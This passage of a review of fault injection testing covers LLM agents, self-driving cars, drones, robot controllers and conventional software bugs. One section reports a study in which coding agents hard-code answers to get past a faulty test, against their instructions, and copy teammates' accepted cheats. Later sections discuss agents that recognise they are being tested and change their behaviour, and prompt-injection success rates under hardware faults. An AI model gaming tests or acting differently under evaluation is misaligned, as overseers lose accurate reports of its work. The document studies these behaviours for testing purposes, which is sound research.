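Truncation lowered success rates the most, and diagnostic methods correctly identified it in only 4.3% of cases. Across all fault types, existing methods named the right type less than 53% of the time and found the faulty step less than 56% of the time. *When Messages Go Wrong* similarly reports that 76.2% of failures caused by partly missing messages gave no immediate sign of trouble, compared with 26.3% of those caused by corrupted content and none of those caused by evidence that never arrived.

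Real truncation can be easier to detect. Many model services label a reply that stopped because it reached its length limit. AgentChaos has a separate compound scenario that shortens the reply and sets this label, so its plain truncation probably omits the label. An agent's program that checks the label would catch a reply that reached its limit, but not one cut short by a broken connection.

A single early fault was particularly damaging in a pipeline, lowering the success rate by up to 83.9 percentage points. Compound faults lowered MapCoder's success rate by up to 86.4 points, and the developers conclude that combining faults amplifies the damage. These two maxima don't support that conclusion, because one fault did almost as much harm as the worst combination. Showing amplification would require measuring the drop from each fault in a combination separately. Some of the scenarios also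 aren't really compound, such as one that only delays a reply without changing its content.

### When agents copy a colleague's cheating

A language-model agent can reject a message from another agent. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found that teams of such agents coped better with faulty members than teams of traditional software agents did, across several network shapes. But agents can pick up bad behaviour from each other even when every message is delivered correctly.

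*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with programming problems that each had one faulty visible test, which every correct program failed. The instructions told agents not to bypass tests or write code for specific test inputs, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could cheat by hard-coding the answer the faulty test expected. Agents could also read a record of their teammates' submissions, which labelled each one "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests.

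In most of the experiments, Vaid planted a cheat in this record, which makes it an injected fault in a teammate's behaviour. One accepted cheat was enough to change what most models did:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 runs.

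In an experiment where the cheats came from live teammates, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The planted cheats are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating, because agents that see a live cheat may be working on a problem where they would be likely to cheat anyway.

The label accounts for part of the effect. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cheating by GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 96% to 68%. But the record also shows agents a method that works, even if the cheat was rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. A test that counted only the cheats the reviewer caught would have given it a nearly perfect score and missed the later cheating.

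Vaid also placed one permanent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. On a second problem, no agent copied the cheat in 3,055 submissions. The evidence that cheating spreads through large networks therefore comes from a single problem, and is weak evidence of how often it would happen elsewhere.

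Cheating carried over mainly within a conversation. When agents moved on to a second problem, where the record was empty, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated, against 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% baseline.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of spread, found with a different method. Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train four open-weight models on programming, which taught the models to cheat. Even agents based on small models then led stronger commercial agents to cheat. The results for individual models may not carry over from one setting to another, though. Vaid points out that Hu and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

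Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the cheat had been accepted than afterwards. When the team's chat contained a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the planted cheat had no label, and 82% cheated if the record marked it as accepted.

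## What do tests on vehicles, drones and faulty hardware show?

A wrong value in an agent's notes stays there until something corrects it, but in a self-driving car, fresh data often replaces a wrong value within a few metres of travel. Many times a second, the car's software senses the road, plans a path and sends commands to the throttle, brake and steering. A single bad command acts only until the next one arrives, and a heavy car hardly changes speed in that time. If the car does speed up, the software can brake a moment later.

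The same fault can therefore be harmless at one moment and dangerous at another. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, express this as a safety margin:

*δ* = *d*(safe) − *d*(stop)

Here *d*(safe) is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and *d*(stop) is the distance it needs to stop. The car is safe as long as *δ* is above zero.

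In one example, a car is travelling at 33.5 m/s (75 mph) when another driver cuts in front, which reduces the margin from 20 metres to 2. The injector then raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car can no longer stop in time. If the car brakes at 5 m/s² (a value chosen here for illustration), an extra 0.3 m/s is enough to use up the margin, because it increases the stopping distance from 112 metres to 114. Before the other driver cut in, the same fault would have left a margin of 18 metres.

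### Random faults rarely cause a crash

*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019), an earlier tool from the same group, injected faults into a neural network that drives a simulated car using one camera. It covered four classes of fault: corrupted sensor data, hardware faults, delayed or lost messages, and noise in the network's weights. The tests measured completed trips, traffic violations per kilometre, and the time from a fault to the first violation, which is how long the system has to correct itself. Violations increased significantly when commands reached the car late, with delays of up to 30 frames, or two seconds. These results were preliminary, but they show that a correct command can be harmful if it arrives late.

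Their next tool, DriveFI, tested two much more complete driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0. In 2,400 simulated drives with DriveAV, the researchers flipped random bits in the results of graphics-processor instructions. Only 1.9% of these faults changed a driving command, and none created a hazard, which they defined as coming within a metre of an obstacle or leaving the lane. The researchers give three reasons: the system soon recalculates everything, it smooths its commands and combines several sensors, and many road situations leave plenty of room for error.

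Even with no hazards in 2,400 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 800. A further 7.35% of the faults made the software crash or hang. Jha and colleagues expect a backup system to handle those cases, but they didn't test one.

Longer faults were more dangerous. In one run, the injector corrupted the throttle for 30 consecutive frames, and the car compensated by braking. In another run, on Apollo, a throttle fault of the same length came too late for the car to stop safely.

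### How DriveFI chooses its faults

Lineage-driven fault injection looks for faults that block every route to a result. DriveFI instead looks for moments when one fault would use up the safety margin. It uses a Bayesian network, a model that links variables by probabilities. The links follow the flow of data in the driving software, from its picture of the road to its commands and then to the car's motion. The selection works as follows:

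1. Train the network on simulated drives, some clean and some with random faults.
2. Drive each test scenario once without faults, and record every variable at each step.
3. Pick a recorded moment at which *δ* is above zero, and a possible fault, such as full throttle.
4. Set the corrupted variable to its faulty value in the network. Cut the links that would normally determine this variable, and keep the recorded values of everything the fault can't affect.
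5. Calculate the most likely speed, heading and steering angle at the next step, and from these the new stopping distance.
6. Keep the fault if the new *δ* is zero or less. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for every moment and fault type.
7. Inject each selected fault in the full simulator to see whether it really creates a hazard.

Step 4 answers a "what if" question about a drive that went well. This takes much less computation than simulating the drive again, because it requires predicting only one step ahead.

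Jha and colleagues ran this on three city scenarios with Apollo:

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Possible faults per scenario | 41 types × 2,400 moments = 98,400 |
| Time to simulate them all, at 9 minutes each | 615 days per scenario |
| Faults selected, all three scenarios | 561 of 295,200 (0.19%) |
| Selected faults that created a hazard | 460 (82%) |
| Moments at which those hazards arose | 68 of 7,200 (0.9%) |
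| Time taken | 4 hours to select, about 54 to simulate |

Most of the dangerous moments came when the software first detected a pedestrian, when the car began to brake, or when it was in a bend. One scenario had no dangerous moments because no other vehicle was in the car's lane.

The researchers report a 3,690-fold speed-up, which is 615 days divided by 4 hours. The 615 days are for an exhaustive search of one scenario, while the 4 hours appear to be the selection time for all three and exclude 54 hours of simulation. Comparing an exhaustive search of all three scenarios with the full 58 hours gives a speed-up of about 760-fold. Neither figure includes the drives needed to train the network.

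Jha and colleagues report that 5,000 random fault injection experiments over several weeks found no hazards. But at least 460 of the 295,200 faults on the Apollo list are hazardous, or about 1 in 640, so 5,000 random draws from that list should have found about eight. The experiments found none partly because 2,400 of them were the bit flips in DriveAV, most of which never changed a command. A random search of the Apollo list would take about four days of simulation per hazard, while DriveFI confirmed about eight hazards an hour.

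The selection is far better than chance, but nobody knows how many hazards it missed. Simulating a random sample of the faults that the network rejected would have given an estimate.

### One flipped bit during a drone flight

Hsiao, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *MAVFI*, flipped a single bit once per flight in the software of a simulated drone. They flew 100 clean and 300 faulted flights in each of four environments, and repeated the faulted flights with an error detector:

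| Environment | Clean | One flipped bit | Flipped bit, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm, without obstacles | 100% | 97.3% | 100% |
| Factory | 100% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Sparse obstacles | 95% | 88.3% | 95% |
| Dense obstacles | 85% | 75.3% | 84.7% |

The pattern resembles DriveFI's, since a detour does little harm when there is nothing to hit. Success rates also don't capture all of the damage. Among flights that arrived, the slowest took up to 93% longer than without faults, which matters for a drone with a small battery.

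Hsiao and colleagues conclude that faults in planning and control matter more than faults in perception. If one cell of the drone's obstacle map is wrong, the neighbouring cells still show the obstacle, but a corrupted waypoint or velocity directly causes a wrong movement. This explanation is convincing, but the measured difference is less so, because the largest drop in success for any component was 8 percentage points, only about two standard errors with 100 flights per component. One perception component, the collision check, was also critical.

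The detector is a small neural network that monitors how much each value changes from one moment to the next. If the changes look abnormal, the software recalculates its control commands, which takes about half a millisecond. This works because a drone's position and speed change smoothly. An agent's data have no such regularity. For example, one flight in a list may leave at 16:40 and the next at 19:15.

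### What the car safety standard asks for

ISO 26262 is the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It assigns safety requirements to four levels of risk, from A (the lowest) to D. The second edition (ISO, 2018) defines a fault injection test as one that uses "special means to introduce faults into the test object during runtime". The stated reason for these tests is that safety mechanisms don't run in normal operation. Netflix tests its fallbacks for the same reason.

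Developers must provide evidence from a list of test methods, and the standard's recommendation depends on the level of risk. These are its recommendations for fault injection when developers combine hardware and software:

| Purpose of the test | Recommended | Highly recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the safety requirements are correctly implemented | A | B, C, D |
| Show that safety mechanisms detect hardware faults | A, B | C, D |

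ISO 26262 concerns harm from malfunctions, so it doesn't cover accidents in which no component is faulty. It also wasn't written with machine learning in mind. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) checks which of the first edition's software techniques still work for a trained model. Fault injection does, since testers can break a neural network's connections or change its weights, but some techniques that rely on reading the code don't.

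*RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) describes testing every fault in a complex car chip as impractical, and proposes a program that learns to choose the next fault by how much each one adds to the test's coverage. *Accelerating Transient Fault Injection Campaigns by using Dynamic HDL Slicing* (2020) instead narrows the list in advance to faults that would make the circuit fail if it had no safety mechanism. This saves time, but the tests can't measure what share of all faults is harmless.

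### Two flipped bits in a language model

A car's software can soon discard a bad calculation, but a damaged weight in a language model affects every later step until someone reloads the model. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, from October 2026, tested this in 6,814 runs across 218 tasks, with faults injected into more than 4,300 of the runs. The researchers flipped two bits of a random weight in each faulted run, because error correction in modern graphics processors can repair a single flipped bit. They mainly used Qwen3.6-27B and repeated some of the tests with Qwen3.8-27B and Granite4.1-30B.

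Earlier studies of such faults examined only the model's answer. An agent can sometimes repair a bad output because it sees what its action did. On AgentDojo, the only one of the three benchmarks with several turns per task, Qwen3.6-27B made a malformed tool call in 11.0% of faulted runs and still completed the task in about a quarter of those. It recovered either by noticing that the intended change hadn't happened or by comparing its call with the inputs the tool expected. Another 11.3% of runs had a "token storm", in which the model repeats one token until it reaches its limit. No agent recovered from a token storm, because the benchmark ends a run when the model produces no valid action.

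Faulted runs produced 38% more output on average, which the researchers attribute to recovery. But 96% of the extra output came from runs with token storms, so most of it resulted from failure rather than recovery.

Under other faults, the agent still wrote fluently and made valid tool calls, but it produced a wrong number or an unjustified change to a transaction. Accuracy on HomeBench, a smart-home benchmark, fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%.

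Faults hardly changed security on average. On AgentDojo with Qwen3.6-27B, attackers' hidden instructions succeeded in 32.7% of clean runs and 32.5% of faulted ones. The researchers then tested the whole benchmark with one fault that had let an attack through. Attacks succeeded 43% of the time, up from 31%, and 92% of the time in the workplace-chat tasks, up from 57%. The model completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before, so measuring task success alone would have missed the damage. Because the researchers chose this fault for its effect, the result shows that such faults exist but not how common they are.

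### Robots with faulty cameras and joints

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction directly into a robot's movements. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, compared two camera faults in such models. Either the image went black, or it froze and the robot kept receiving an old picture. A frozen image resembles the stale departure time, since it looks normal but is out of date. These are the results for one model, π0.5, with 150 simulated runs per condition:

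| Camera fault | Success, fault from the start | Success, fault after the gripper closes | Runs with sustained high force, fault from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Room view black | 23% | 66% | 1% |
| Room view frozen | 3% | 7% | 37% |
| Wrist view black | 21% | 77% | 0% |
| Wrist view frozen | 0% | 69% | 36% |

High force here means more than 100 newtons for at least five steps in a row. Frozen images were much more dangerous than black ones, although both made most runs fail when the fault was present from the start. With a frozen image, the robot at first moves almost exactly as it would with a working camera, but its commands fit the real scene less and less as it moves away from the position in the old picture.

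Successful runs weren't always safe. Nine of ten trials on a real robot with a black room view succeeded, but in two of those nine the robot touched something it shouldn't have.

A temporary hardware fault can make a robot fail even after the fault is gone. Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, locked one joint of a simulated arm at a time. The model π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of runs with a healthy arm and in 0% to 87% with a locked joint, depending on the joint. Locking a joint made some tasks physically impossible, but extra friction also lowered success on tasks that the arm could still do. When the researchers locked a joint and later released it, longer locks reduced the success rate more. By the time they released the joint, the arm was in a position from which the model often couldn't recover.

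### Robots with a language model as planner

A failure under an injected fault may have nothing to do with the planner. *Alpha* (Joy, 2026) therefore compared a planner based on Llama 3, a very old model, with a fixed script on the same simulated tasks, in which a robot arm had to pick up a block and put it down elsewhere. With physical faults, both succeeded in the same 33 of 60 runs.

This shows that when a block slips out of the gripper, the planner isn't necessarily at fault. It doesn't show that language models handle physical faults as well as any other planner could, because both planners made one plan at the start and had no routine for picking up a dropped block. The outcomes of 40 of the 60 runs were also predictable, because 10 had no fault, 15 had a delay too small to matter, and in 15 the fault sent the arm to the wrong place whatever the plan.

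The camera delay was weaker than intended. Joy requested delays of up to 1.5 seconds, but the simulator had stored only half a second of images, so all three settings produced the same delay. With that delay, the block appeared 2.5 centimetres too high, which the gripper could tolerate.

Over all 75 pairs of runs, the script succeeded in 64% and the language model in 44%. The whole difference comes from a fault that damages the text of the plan. The script doesn't write its plan as text, so this fault didn't apply to it.

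In *BT-Agent*, Hübel, Lilja and colleagues (2026) tested whether improving the program around the planner helps. In their design, a language model chooses among fixed skills, such as driving to an object, and simple checks inside each skill can stop the robot without waiting for the model. They first injected faults in a text-only simulation. Some faults returned an error, while others reported success even though the robot had stopped short or a button hadn't been pressed.

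With a 27-billion-parameter model, BT-Agent and a standard ReAct agent both succeeded in 62.9% of runs without faults. With faults, BT-Agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs and the ReAct agent in 54.9%. With 483 runs each, this 1.8-point gap is smaller than the standard error of about 3 points, if the runs are independent, although Hübel and colleagues describe it as a lead for BT-Agent.

The evidence for the built-in checks is much stronger. On a real four-legged robot, they cut the commanded speed to zero in a median of 19 milliseconds. The model's next action came 3.2 to 3.9 seconds after the interruption. A robot moving at one metre per second would travel about 2 centimetres before the checks cut the commanded speed, and more than 3 metres before the model's next action.

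### Applying these methods to software agents

DriveFI's main idea is to choose faults with a quick calculation and confirm them with a full run, which should also work for agents. Before the flight agent changes the reservation, it can repeat or correct most of its steps. A tester can therefore take a run without injected faults, list the values that the change depends on, and corrupt those first.

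Predicting which faults will do harm is hard because each agent task needs its own margin, whereas the same equations give a car's stopping distance on every road. In the flight example, flight 212 leaves 20 minutes before the customer's limit of 17:00, so a false departure time does harm only if it is more than 20 minutes later than the real one. That rule doesn't help test whether the agent picks the right seat or applies the right fare. Some tasks, such as choosing the correct passenger, have no margin.

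Agents also lack the constant stream of new measurements that corrects errors in a car or a drone. The flight agent may read the departure time once and rely on it for the rest of the task. The nearest equivalent is to show the agent the current value just before it acts, as in the clinic-booking experiment.

Hard limits are also easier to set for machines. A maximum joint speed or a minimum battery level applies to every task, and a robot on the ground can usually stop while its planner decides what to do. For an agent, stopping halfway can do harm, as with the $60 payment, so a tester has to define a safe stopping point for each sequence of actions and inject faults before and after it.

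A simplified simulator can give much too favourable results, even for robots. Hübel and colleagues ran 39 tasks without injected faults in both their text simulator and one with realistic vision and movement. Of the 293 runs that succeeded in the text simulator, only 168 (57%) also succeeded in the realistic one. Most agent tests use simulated tools that resemble the text simulator. Testers can check how much this simplification affects results by running the same fault-free tasks on the simulated tools and on a sandboxed copy of the real service.

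## Do injected faults resemble the faults that occur in use?

Simulated tools can make a task easier than it is on a real service, and injected faults can be just as unlike real ones. Engineers call the closeness of the match representativeness. Natella's doctoral thesis (2011) defines it as how well the injected faults and the workload represent what the system will meet in operation. For the flight agent, a fault can be realistic or unrealistic in four respects:

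- Kind: a real search may return an outdated time, but it is unlikely to return a price of −$50.
- Place: an outdated timetable affects both departure and arrival times, in every tool that reads it. An injector may change one field of one reply.
- Timing: a payment service can fail before or after it charges the card.
- Frequency: timeouts may be a hundred times as common as outdated times, or the other way round.

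### Injected bugs and real ones

Researchers who study conventional software first compared the kinds of fault they injected with the kinds that occur in use. Early injectors corrupted memory and processor registers, which imitates hardware faults well but software bugs less well. In *On the Emulation of Software Faults by Software Fault Injection*, Madeira, Costa and Vieira (2000) found that one such tool, Xception, couldn't reproduce about 44% of the real bugs they tried.

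Durães and Madeira (2006), in *Emulation of Software Faults*, based their injected faults on bugs in deployed programs. They classified 668 bugs, and 18 types covered 67.6% of them. In 64% of the bugs, the programmer had left something out, such as a check or a function call. Wrong code made up 33% and unnecessary code 3%. An earlier study of an IBM operating system had found similar proportions of the main classes, so testers could reuse the list of 18 types for programs without bug records of their own.

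Copying the common types turned out not to be enough. Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues (2013), in *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection*, injected bugs of these types into two databases and an operating system. They argued that a bug most tests catch can't represent the bugs that reach users, because the developers would have fixed it before release. Natella's thesis gives the details. The researchers ran each faulty version against 50 of the developers' own tests, 3.8 million runs in all, and classed a bug as unrepresentative if more than half of the tests failed:

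| System | Bugs injected | Unrepresentative |
|---|---|---|
| MySQL (database) | 39,539 | 14.6% |
| PostgreSQL (database) | 32,915 | 23.1% |
| RTEMS (operating system) | 3,962 | 72.2% |

The exact threshold hardly matters, since most bugs made either fewer than 20% or more than 90% of the tests fail. The researchers also ran a heavier workload for 30 minutes on each of about 9,200 of the MySQL bugs that at most three tests had caught. Only 2.4% caused a failure, so these bugs were hard to find.

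The file and function containing a bug affected whether it escaped the tests, but the bug's type made no detectable difference. A tester who injects realistic types of bug everywhere will therefore run many unrealistic experiments, especially in well-tested software like RTEMS.

This criterion tests realism only indirectly, because a very odd bug in a rarely used function would also survive testing. Still, testers could apply the same filter to agents by leaving out faults that a tool's own tests would probably catch. The filter might exclude some of ToolMaze's impossible values, but it would keep an outdated departure time.

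### What a faulty component passes on

Most agent injectors alter a tool's reply rather than the tool itself. Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors*, examined the equivalent shortcut in conventional software. They put 2,957 bugs into three widely used libraries and recorded what each library then passed to the calling program.

Existing injectors usually changed a single return value or a few bits. In the experiment, 75% of wrong return values came with other corrupted data that the program could read. The share was 100% for two of the libraries and 55% for the third. In SQLite, a database library, 22.5% of failures involved a wrong return value, so a program that checked only that value would have missed most of them.

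The errors described as "actual" in the title also came from injected bugs, because such mature libraries have too few known bugs to study. The experiment therefore shows that altering an output is a poor imitation of altering the code, but it does not show how well either matches natural bugs. This gives agent testers a reason to break a copy of the tool or its data when possible, rather than alter its output. For example, if a tester loads an old timetable into a sandboxed search tool, all the fields that depend on the timetable will be wrong together.

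Timing is harder to reproduce. In field studies that Natella reviews, 20% to 40% of bugs depended on timing or on the state of the surrounding system, and such bugs often disappear on a retry. Natella also injected ordinary code bugs into an air traffic control system. Most took effect early in the run, and the injections left 35% of the system's states untested. Controlling when the faults took effect reduced this to 5%. An injector that always corrupts the flight agent's first search likewise never tests a fault that occurs between the payment and the booking.

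### Where the faults in agent tests come from

Three of the fault lists described earlier have quite different origins:

| Test | Source of the list | How often each fault occurs in the test |
|---|---|---|
| ReliabilityBench | Types of fault that each have a plausible cause, such as an inconsistent cache for stale data | Preset weights |
| AgentCheck | 56 scenarios adapted from two other benchmarks and 64 new ones | Ten scenarios of each type |
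| MAS-FIRE | A review of benchmarks and research on failures | Each type on every task where it applies |

None of the three takes its fault frequencies from records of agents in use. Gupta cites no field data for ReliabilityBench's fault rate or its mix of faults. The mix also changes with the intensity setting. The light setting has only timeouts, delays and empty replies. Stale data appears only at the medium setting, which Gupta used for the experiments. At the heavy setting, changed field names and cascading failures make up 40% of the faults. An agent that did worse at the heavy setting might therefore be reacting to different kinds of faults as well as to more faults.

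Fault injection can also start from a catalogue of observed failures. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, by Cemri and colleagues, lists fourteen failure modes. According to Mazumder and Lia, these cover system design, coordination between agents and the checking of outputs, and their rates depend on the framework that connects the agents. This would make it harder to apply frequencies from one framework to another than it was for conventional bugs, which occurred in similar proportions in different programs.

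Testers can't directly inject the entries in such a catalogue, because it lists failures rather than their causes. An answer may go unchecked because of a vague prompt, a lost message or a model error, and each calls for a different injection. The catalogue is more useful for finding gaps in the sets of faults that testers inject. MAS-FIRE covers coordination in detail, but its only fault aimed directly at checking is the instruction to trust another agent. ToolMaze injects faults only into the tools' replies.

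Failures that occurred without an injector show other gaps in the three fault lists. Most of the 95 natural failures traced in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* began with an agent's own wrong decision or invented fact. MAS-FIRE injects faults of this sort, but ReliabilityBench and AgentCheck don't. None of the three includes a fault like the one in Leong's memory tool, which confirmed each save and then discarded the content, though a single case can't show how common such lost writes are.

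A company that already runs an agent can count faults in its own logs, but the count will overstate the share of explicit faults because implicit faults leave no error there. To estimate the rate of implicit faults, the company has to compare a random sample of replies with a reliable source. For example, if 1,000 sampled departure times are all correct, the true error rate is probably below 0.3%.

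### Why frequency matters

The share of faults that a system survives is a weighted average:

*c* = Σ *pᵢhᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of faults occurring in use that are of type *i*, and *hᵢ* is the share of those type-*i* faults that the system survives. Injection experiments measure *hᵢ*, but *pᵢ* has to come from another source.

Suppose an agent survives 95% of timeouts and 40% of stale values in testing. If one fault in ten in use is a stale value and the rest are timeouts, it survives about 90% of faults (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40%). If half are stale values, the same agent with the same test results survives about 68%.

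The weights can also change which agent looks better. In Mazumder and Lia's experiment, the simpler of the two Gemini 2.5 Flash agents passed 40 of 40 scenarios with execution faults and 19 of 40 with data-quality faults. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 39 and 29. If nine in ten faults were execution faults and the rest data-quality faults, both agents would pass about 95% of the time. If the two were equally common, DeepSeek would pass 85% and Gemini 74%. AgentCheck's total out of 120 weights each category equally, which is a reasonable default but isn't based on the mix of faults in any real service.

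Natella describes a case from conventional software. Ng and Chen had designed a file cache, which holds data in memory before writing it to disk, and estimated how often a crash of the operating system would corrupt the disk. They weighted the same types of fault in three ways:

| Weights | Estimated corruption rate |
|---|---|
| All types equal | 1.08% ± 0.87 |
| Bug records from IBM's MVS | 0.18% ± 0.17 |
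| Bug records from Tandem's NonStop-UX | 1.25% ± 1.29 |

The highest estimate is seven times the lowest. The main reason is probably that synchronisation bugs, which rarely corrupted data in the pair's related experiments, have a weight of 63.5% in the MVS records and zero in the Tandem records. The margins of error overlap, so the real difference could be much smaller. Even perfect experiments would not show which set of bug records to use, because that depends on the system the cache will run on.

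### False values written by another model

When a fault has to be plausible, testers often ask a language model to write it. The result may be easier to spot than a natural error, for example if the style changes halfway through a document, or harder, because the model was told to be convincing. To imitate hallucinations, Jia and colleagues had GPT-5 mini replace facts with plausible falsehoods, remove words of doubt such as "likely", or add invented steps of reasoning. Natural errors sometimes come with such words of doubt, which can warn a reader, so removing them can make an injected error harder to notice than a natural one.

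How often agents adopt injected falsehoods can depend heavily on the instructions for writing them, as well as on the agent. In Yang and colleagues' search experiment, agents adopted plausible false answers far more often than answers to an unrelated question.

The choice of model used to write the hallucinations may also affect the results. With these hallucinations injected, MetaGPT kept 45% of its successes when it ran on GPT-5 and 23% when it ran on DeepSeek-V3. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-5's stronger reasoning, because it compared what it received with the original task. That is plausible, but GPT-5 may also have recognised the mistakes more easily because a smaller model from the same family wrote them. Repeating the test with hallucinations written by another company's model would help to separate the two explanations.

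Testers could check this more directly by collecting wrong replies from real tools, having a model write a false reply to each of the same requests, and comparing how often agents accept each kind. The two replies in each pair should have the same correct answer and be wrong by the same amount, because otherwise the comparison would mostly measure how plausible the replies are.

Testers can use real, out-of-date values as stale data. The outdated population of India in AgentCheck is a real census figure, and an airline could use last month's timetable. These values are realistic in kind, but the test doesn't show how often a tool would return them.

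### When an agent recognises the test

An agent might also work out that it is in a test and behave differently. Placeholder customer names, a database with only a few flights, or identically worded error messages can reveal that an airline is simulated. An agent that suspects a test might check every value more carefully than usual, which would make it look more robust than it is. It might also take more risks because it assumes no real customer will be charged.

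Agents change their behaviour when they expect faults. In ToolMaze, Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled transient errors much better when the prompt warned that tools might fail. If a model inferred that it was being tested, that could therefore have a large effect on its behaviour. But the warning in ToolMaze was explicit, so the result doesn't show that the model would infer a test from subtler clues.

Subtracting the results of faulted runs from those of clean runs doesn't necessarily remove the effect of an agent recognizing a test, because the fault itself can reveal the test. For example, an agent may recognize the test only in the faulted run, where a search result lists a price of −$50. An outdated time is less likely to reveal the test, which is another reason to prefer realistic faults.

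Remarks about being tested in an agent's written reasoning can confirm that it suspected a test. Their absence is weaker evidence, because many models provide only summaries of their reasoning and an agent may not write down everything that affects its choice. A better experiment would inject the same fault into two groups of runs, one with obviously artificial customers and the other with records that look like the airline's own. If the agent checks departure times more often in the first group, the artificial details are affecting the result. If it behaves the same in both, it may still have recognised both as tests.

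Containing a test for safety limits how realistic it can be. An agent can sometimes detect that it is in a sandbox, for instance when it can't reach any outside website. Testers can make the sandbox more realistic by copying the real service's data formats, delays and error messages.

### What an unrealistic fault can still reveal

An injected fault can lead an engineer to a real defect even if that fault will never occur in use. Natella describes software for a neurosurgical device that moves a small seed through a patient's brain by setting the electric current in a coil. Testers corrupted the values that individual lines of code produced and recorded how often the outcome was still acceptable. It was always acceptable for most of the lines and functions listed, but only 48% of the time for one line.

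The engineers read the code around that line and found a real defect, even if the corrupted values were unlikely to occur in use. The program checked that the current was within its safe range, but then processed the value further and sent it to the hardware without checking it again. The engineers moved the check to after the last calculation.

The same applies to agents. If the flight agent offers a customer a ticket for −$50, it evidently doesn't check prices for plausibility, and its developers can add a check without knowing how often the search tool returns negative prices. But Natella warns that unrealistic faults can lead developers to waste effort on protection that a system will never need. A range check on prices is easy to add, but a second supplier of flight data might be expensive, and whether it is worth the money depends on how often the first supplier's data is wrong.

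## What does a passed or failed test prove?

When the flight agent offers a ticket for −$50, the missing check is obvious, but most failures are harder to interpret. Suppose the injector blocks the flight change, the tool still reports success, and the agent tells the customer the new booking is in place. This is false, but the agent may have seen nothing that contradicted the tool.

Xincheng He and colleagues built *SSCBench*, published in October 2026, to tell these situations apart. They argue that a tester can blame an agent for ignoring contrary evidence only if the agent saw that evidence before first using the false value.

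### When the evidence arrived

The researchers look for four events in each run. In the blocked flight change, these are:

- *t*(fault): the agent receives the false "success" message.
- *t*(evidence): the agent has seen enough to refute the message, for example by reading the reservation and finding the old flight still in it.
- *t*(use): the agent first says or does something that depends on whether the change went through, rightly or wrongly.
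- *t*(reliance): the agent first treats the false message as true.

The evidence is timely if *t*(evidence) is before *t*(use), late if it is after, and absent if the evidence never comes. The researchers sort runs by *t*(use) because *t*(reliance) exists only in runs where the agent adopted the fault. In the false-success test, *t*(use) and *t*(reliance) were the same in every such run.

Related information counts as evidence against a faulty reply only if it comes from a source at least as authoritative as that reply, concerns the same reservation and request, and is independent of the injected change. It must also show that the value is false using only what the agent can know. For example, a shop's product record lists the valid versions of a product, but the agent can't use it to detect a wrong entry in a customer's order until it knows which version the customer bought.

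SSCBench has 120 cases from τ-bench's airline and shop tasks, 30 for each of four faults. The researchers accepted a case only after finding a permitted sequence of calls that would reveal the evidence in time. They tested five models, each of which first had to solve a task without the fault. This gave 1,191 faulted runs, and the fault took effect in all but two. These are the results from the first repetition:

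| Fault | Where the contrary evidence is | Runs that adopted the fault |
|---|---|---|
| A return date earlier than the outbound flight | In the same reply | 149 of 149 |
| The wrong type of payment method | In the same reply | 89 of 150 |
| The wrong version of an ordered item | In a product record, which the agent may have to look up | 47 of 58 |
| A false "success" message | In the reservation, which the agent has to read again | 101 of 141 |

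The return-date result is a clear case of overlooked evidence, since the reply contradicted itself and every agent accepted it. The false-success result looks similar until one separates the runs by when the evidence arrived:

| Contrary evidence | Runs | Runs that adopted the false success |
|---|---|---|
| Timely | 57 | 17 |
| Late | 27 | 27 |
| Absent | 57 | 57 |

Agents believed the false message in 72% of all runs, but in 30% of the runs where they had timely evidence against it. That 30% is an average over models that behaved very differently. With timely evidence, GPT-5.6 Luna believed the message in one of 29 runs, and DeepSeek Flash in more than half of 25. DeepSeek V4 Pro believed it in all 30 of its runs but never saw the evidence, so the test can't show how it responds to a contradiction.

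In 26 of the 27 runs where the agent saw the evidence late, it no longer endorsed the false message at the end, compared with 3 of the 17 where it had adopted the message despite timely evidence. But a late correction doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If it has ordered a taxi for the new flight, someone still has to cancel the taxi. A single "recovery" score wouldn't distinguish between avoiding the error, withdrawing it later and repairing its effects.

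### Should the agent have checked?

One could reply that a careful agent would have reread the reservation before telling the customer anything. The agent could do so in every case, and Luna saw the evidence in time in all 29 runs.

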